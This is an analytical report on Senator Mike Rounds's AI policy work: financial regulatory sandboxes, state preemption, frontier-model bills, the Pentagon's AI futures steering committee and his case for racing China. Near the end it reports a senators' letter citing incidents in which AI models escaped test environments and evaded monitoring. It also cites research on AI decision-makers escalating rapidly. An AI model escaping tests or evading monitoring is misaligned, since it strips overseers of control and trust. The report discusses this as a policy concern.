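Rounds has worked longest on AI in finance. He argues that the industry has used AI for decades under other names, such as modelling and predictive analytics, and has unusually good data. His favourite example is fraud. According to his office's *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Banking Hearing on AI*, he told a Banking Committee hearing that criminals using invented identities had cost banks nearly $50 billion in a year and that as many as 95% of these identities went undetected. An AI system can compare millions of accounts and detect, for instance, that dozens of supposed strangers share a phone number.

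His main opponent on the subject was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for firms that use AI or similar tools to guide investors. If a trading app steered customers towards funds that earned the firm more money, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict of interest. Rounds told SDPB that he agreed with the aim of stopping firms from manipulating customers. But he thought the rule was so broad that firms would stop showing people some useful products, and so convoluted that nobody could enforce it.

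Rounds later said that he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had led the opposition that stopped the rule. The change of administration in January 2025, which brought new leadership to the SEC, probably mattered at least as much.

Rounds reintroduced his own proposal, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, in July 2025, on the day he chaired his first hearing of the Banking Committee's subcommittee on securities and insurance. The witnesses came from Nasdaq, IBM and the insurance broker Aon. Rounds, who used to work in insurance, noted that insurers still found it "exceptionally difficult" to write policies for businesses that use AI, because they understood the risks so poorly. He said his bill would let firms experiment without "outdated rules that don't fit today's technology", according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Securities,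 Insurance and Investments Subcommittee Hearing*. At the earlier hearing he had said that much financial regulation was already technology-neutral, which makes the need for exceptions less obvious.

The bill would create an "innovation lab" at each of seven financial regulators, a regulatory sandbox where firms can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Suppose a national bank in Sioux Falls has an AI tool that decides on small loans based on how money moves through an applicant's account. The bank hopes to lend to people with little credit history, whom it now turns down.

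1. The bank applies to its primary regulator, which for a national bank is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It could not pick a more lenient agency.
2. It has to show that the test will serve the public interest, including consumer protection. It might offer evidence that the tool approves more creditworthy applicants without treating any racial group unfairly.
3. It also has to show that the tool will make it more efficient or competitive. Deciding on a loan in minutes instead of days would probably be enough.
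4. Finally, it has to show that the test poses no systemic risk, meaning a danger to the financial system as a whole. A trial with a few thousand small loans would pass easily.
5. If the regulator agrees, the bank tries the tool on real applicants while the regulator watches. The bank learns whether the loans are repaid, and the regulator learns how the tool behaves before other banks adopt it.

These conditions come from a summary that Rounds's office issued, which Dakota War College's *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services* reproduces.

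The dispute is about which rules the regulator may relax. For example, federal law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons, which is hard if an AI tool weighs thousands of details in ways the lender's staff cannot follow. If the regulator excused a lender from this rule during the test, an applicant whom the tool had wrongly rejected might never find out why. The ban on systemic risk would not help, because a tool can treat thousands of people unfairly without endangering the financial system.

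Consumer advocates object that the labs would let companies waive financial regulations for AI. In August 2026 a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate to drop the labs, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy group, wrote to Senate leaders with the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, and published a statement titled *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

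The sponsors reply that the bill already protects consumers, because a firm has to prove that its test will serve the public before it can start. Rounds said the labs would "strike a balance" between innovation and consumer protection. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and cosponsor, said the bill put "critical parameters in place to look after the public interest". The requirement is a fair answer to the charge that the bill ignores consumers, but it makes their protection depend on how strictly each regulator judges applications. People applying for a loan may not know that they are part of a test the bank chose to join.

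At the earlier hearing, Rounds said that lending algorithms "can't exist in a black box" and that "human control is necessary". Applying that standard would settle much of the dispute. A sandbox that always required lenders to explain their decisions would meet the first demand and answer one of the strongest objections.

The bill came closest to passing in 2026 as part of the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency. In May the Banking Committee voted 15 to 9, with support from both parties, to adopt Rounds's amendment adding the labs, according to Unchained's *CLARITY Act Clears Senate Banking Committee in Bipartisan 15-9 Vote*. But the labs now depended on the outcome of a fight over cryptocurrency. The CLARITY Act lost a Senate vote on 15 September and stalled, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

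### State laws and frontier models

Rounds has said less about general rules for AI than about its use in particular industries. He favours light regulation and has warned that halting progress could be more dangerous than the technology itself. He also points out that anything illegal before AI is still illegal, so prosecutors can already charge someone who uses it to commit fraud. He wants financial regulators to wait for Congress before writing new rules. That would leave the decision to elected officials, but banks and investment firms could go without new rules for years if Congress cannot agree.

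Rounds's clearest vote on general AI policy was against a proposal in a 2025 budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried to negotiate a shorter ban with Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

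South Dakota's attorney general, Marty Jackley, had personally asked Rounds and John Thune, the state's other senator, to oppose the ban. Jackley feared it would block state laws against AI-generated child pornography and election deepfakes. He thanked both men afterwards in *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025).

The vote does not show that Rounds opposes preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. The 2025 ban would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so a senator could reject it and still want a single national standard. With only one vote against, the result is also weak evidence of any individual senator's views. Rounds does not appear to have explained his vote publicly or taken a position on preemption since.

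The question returned in September 2026 with the debate over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI companies had warned that these models posed national security risks, and members of both parties proposed responses. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control. A draft under negotiation in the Senate went further and would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

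Republicans disagreed about whether to act at all. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he told Axios, referring to frontier models. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that members of the Congress elected in November want stricter rules, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

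Rounds has taken no clear public position on any of these proposals, although he co-chairs the AI Caucus and has written a bill about the military consequences of artificial general intelligence. The nearest evidence is his cautious response to Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier plan, but that dates from 2023 and is too old to show what he thinks now. The same month, he told Bloomberg Government that senators should not be afraid of AI. "It is a machine and it's a machine that is programmed," he said. This is misleading about frontier models, because developers train them on huge amounts of data instead of writing out instructions for their behaviour. That is one reason developers cannot fully predict what a model will do.

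On 2 October 2026, a month before his re-election, Rounds joined two representatives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at a public event in Rapid City. KOTA Radio's *South Dakota Mines to Host AI Forum Featuring Senator Mike Rounds* (2026) named them as Anthony Cimino and Dylan Shields. Shields, an engineer, showed how AI could write software and analyse data. Audience members asked about privacy, accountability and the safety of more powerful systems, and the representatives replied that human oversight remained essential.

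Rounds called for more investment in AI, which he said could speed up progress in medicine and manufacturing. He also said that AI needed the public's trust and that students should keep learning to think critically as they used it more, according to KOTA Radio's *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The station did not report what rules, if any, he thought Congress should set for companies like Anthropic.

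## Preparing the Pentagon for advanced AI

In July 2025 Rounds introduced a bill to create a committee through which the Pentagon's leaders would plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The NDAA that became law that December created a very similar committee, with a different name and more attention to risk. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

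### The AGI Steering Committee

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". It distinguished them from narrow AI, which does specific tasks in a defined field. A program that finds ships in satellite photographs is narrow AI, however good it is. A system that could also plan supply convoys, write software and draft a budget would be much closer to AGI.

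The definition does not say which tasks count, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model qualified if it planned and wrote software better than most officers but lost track of a month-long project. The word "potential" loosens the test further, since a system could pass before anyone had shown that it could do the work. A stricter definition from IBM, quoted in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, requires AI to match people "across any task".

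The bill gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it jointly. Other members would include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. Unlike technical experts, these officials could make the Army or Navy act on a forecast of AI progress, though the experts might produce a better forecast.

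The committee would have five duties:

1. Study where AI is heading, including new models, AI agents, chips and infrastructure.
2. Assess the progress of American adversaries towards AGI.
3. Analyse the military uses of AGI and its implications for the Pentagon.
4. Write a strategy for adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails, measurable goals and ways to pay for it.
5. Analyse the threat from an adversary's AGI and develop defences against it.

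The fourth duty was based on the assumption that the military would adopt AGI. It included purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as suggested ways to pay for this. For example, the Pentagon could promise to buy computing time from a data centre before a company had built it, which would help the company borrow the money for construction.

The deputy secretary would send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate would end on 31 December 2027.

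### From the bill to the law

S. 2604 itself went no further than the Armed Services Committee. Its one listed cosponsor, Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, joined on 20 November 2025 (GovInfo, 2025). Like the Cyber Act of War Act, the proposal needed the NDAA to advance.

The bill may not have come first. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 26–1 on 9 July to send its NDAA to the full Senate, according to its *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, and Rounds introduced S. 2604 three weeks later. He may have been restating a section the committee had already drafted, perhaps with his help, or senators may have added his proposal to the NDAA afterwards.

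The U.S. House of Representatives' version of the NDAA, the *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), included a related provision, section 235, on studying advanced AI, national security and strategic competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* traces the final text to that section and to section 1626 of the Senate's version. The group, which lobbies on AI policy, says it helped shape both.

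Leaders of the two armed services committees released their compromise version of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 8 December. The House passed it 312–112 and the Senate 77–20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Section 1535 covers the AI steering committee, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section in full.

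| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Deadline, co-chairs and members | 1 April 2026; deputy secretary and vice chairman; senior officers and officials | Same |
| Definition of AGI | Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | None, though the text still uses the term |
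| General policy | No separate duty | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and for reducing its risks |
| Forecasts | AI's current trajectory | Forecasts over several time horizons |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | Uses and implications of AGI | Effects on technology, doctrine, training, resources and future commanders |
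| Adoption strategy | Ethical and policy guardrails, new funding methods, public-private partnerships | Adds technical guardrails, human decision-making and the ability to override AI; drops the funding methods and partnerships |
| Defence | Strategies against an adversary's AGI | Strategies against an adversary's advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |
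| Report and expiry | 31 January 2027; 31 December 2027 | Same |

Rounds's bill and the enacted text have the same members and dates and nearly the same list of technologies to study, including neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's design. The two clearly share a source, and Rounds deserves credit for sponsoring the shared structure. These similarities do not connect him with the new duties on governance and risk. His bill asked for guardrails, but only the enacted text states that they should preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse.

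Even the enacted wording is loose, requiring guardrails that maintain "appropriate" human decision-making "to the extent practical". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows a person to study an area and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Section 1535 also calls for the committee to assess whether people can override AI, but it does not require every system to have an off switch.

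Dropping the definition of AGI lets the committee start planning without first settling whether AGI has arrived. The committee's general policy has to cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Taken literally, that wording would exclude a system as soon as it existed, just when the military might begin to use it. The separate adoption strategy mostly fills this gap because it covers advanced and general-purpose AI without the same limit.

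In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but the office's mission stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. If officials use it for AI in general, Congress cannot infer from it how close the Pentagon thinks AGI is.

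### What the committee can do

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, but the law did not require an announcement.

On 3 March Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on plans for the Pentagon committee. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks wanted the Pentagon committee to estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI and to look for ways to detect secret data centres. He also asked whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one side gained a lasting lead.

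The committee's main strength is that its members have the authority to act on its conclusions. If it concluded that commanders must be able to stop any AI planning tool in the middle of an operation, the deputy secretary could order the services to test their tools for this, and the under secretary for acquisition could require it in new contracts. A panel of outside advisers could only recommend these steps. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

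The committee's members are also very busy, and Congress gave it no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that members may delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hardest disagreements. On a quarterly schedule, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. After that deadline, it has eleven months left but no further deadlines, so Congress would have to use hearings and letters to keep it working.

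The committee cannot appropriate money, and section 1535 gives it no power of its own to approve or ban a weapon. Section 1533 is less ambitious but easier to enforce. It creates a team that must write a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assess the major ones by January 2028. The team must also brief Congress as it reaches its main milestones, so Congress will know if it falls behind, whereas a weak AGI forecast from the committee would be much harder to spot.

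In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would add preparing for AGI to the duties of the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Unlike the steering committee, that office does not expire in 2027.

### Rounds's case for speed

Rounds explained his urgency in October 2025 at a lunch held by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group. According to the society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China*, he argued that AI will let machines "make decisions at a rate that human people can't make", that China is developing the same technology, and that the United States therefore has to get there first.

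His best example was the Red Sea, where American destroyers had less than 12 seconds to respond to attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. A crew that had to wait for an admiral's permission could lose the ship. Rounds said that Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, would also depend on AI to identify objects and detect attacks.

This is a convincing case for automating missile defence, but it has little bearing on AGI. Shooting down a missile is a narrow task, and Rounds's own bill distinguished such tasks from general intelligence. For decades, Navy ships have carried guns that can automatically track and fire at incoming missiles. Decisions that would call for something closer to AGI, such as how to respond to a blockade, usually allow hours or days, so a president would gain little by making them in 12 seconds.

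Speed could even make those decisions worse. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes under time pressure. If two countries each let such a system respond to the other's moves, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before anyone had checked the alarm. This risk is a reason to use the fastest automation for defending against missiles and to make decisions about starting or widening a war more slowly.

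Rounds's evidence about China was mainly about electricity. He said that China had more than 3,000 gigawatts of power and was adding over 300 a year, while the United States was not building enough. Data centres need huge amounts of electricity, but a country's total supply does not show how much of it goes to AI or how good its models are, which also depends on chips and researchers. Banks, who shares Rounds's concern about China, was still asking the Pentagon in March 2026 for its estimate of the gap between the two countries. Section 1535 is also cautiously worded, requiring the committee to look at "any pursuit" of AGI by adversaries.

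The argument is weakest on what would happen if the United States came second. Rounds said that Americans had to win "or else we're going to be speaking Chinese", but he did not explain how a Chinese lead in AI would lead to that. Banks's question about AI that speeds up AI research suggests a more serious version of the argument. If each generation of AI quickly built a better one, a lead of a few months could grow too large to close. If progress were steadier, the country behind could copy, buy or develop much of what it lacked, as countries have done with many other weapons. Banks acknowledged that nobody knows which will happen.

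Rounds told the Ripon Society that he would like China to become a competitor instead of an adversary, but that "it takes two people to agree on that". James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, is more hopeful about talks. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). The two views are compatible, since rivals can compete for the best AI and still share an interest in preventing accidents.

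### Safety and human control

The main objection to Rounds's argument is that officials who believe they are in a race will cut the testing and supervision that slow them down. The Pentagon's recent policy gives this objection some support. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included the line "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues quote its instruction to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Defense One criticized the strategy in the headline of its article *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

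Hegseth has also listed "test and evaluation" as a barrier to progress. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team that can waive any requirement not set by law. Meanwhile, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

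These are Hegseth's decisions, and they do not show that Rounds wants less testing. But his argument sets no obvious limit on haste. If losing the race would mean losing the country's independence, almost any delay looks unacceptable, including one to fix a dangerous fault.

Speed and safety do not always conflict. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Horowitz blames a "false dichotomy" between them for some of the Pentagon's trouble in moving AI beyond successful pilot projects. Commanders are unlikely to rely on a system they do not trust, and good tests give them a reason to trust it. A missile-defence system that mistook an airliner for a missile would probably set the technology back by years.

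Hegseth's waiver team makes it matter whether a safeguard is written into law. The team cannot waive section 1535, so the Pentagon must still write the guardrails Congress asked for. But unless Congress enacted those guardrails, they would be department policy, which a later secretary could weaken.

Rounds gave a partial answer to the objection on 13 October 2026, in a letter with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The letter said that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes their requests:

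- faster work on federal safety and security standards, with enough money and expertise to keep up with new models
- independent government testing for serious national security risks, including at the Energy Department's laboratories
- testing by qualified outside organisations as well

The letter shows that Rounds takes the danger of losing control of AI more seriously than the Ripon Society talk suggested. It also fits his wish for speed, because more testers could find faults sooner. But testing protects people only if a bad result can hold a system back. Rounds does not appear to have said how long a delay he would accept if he thought China was about to pull ahead.
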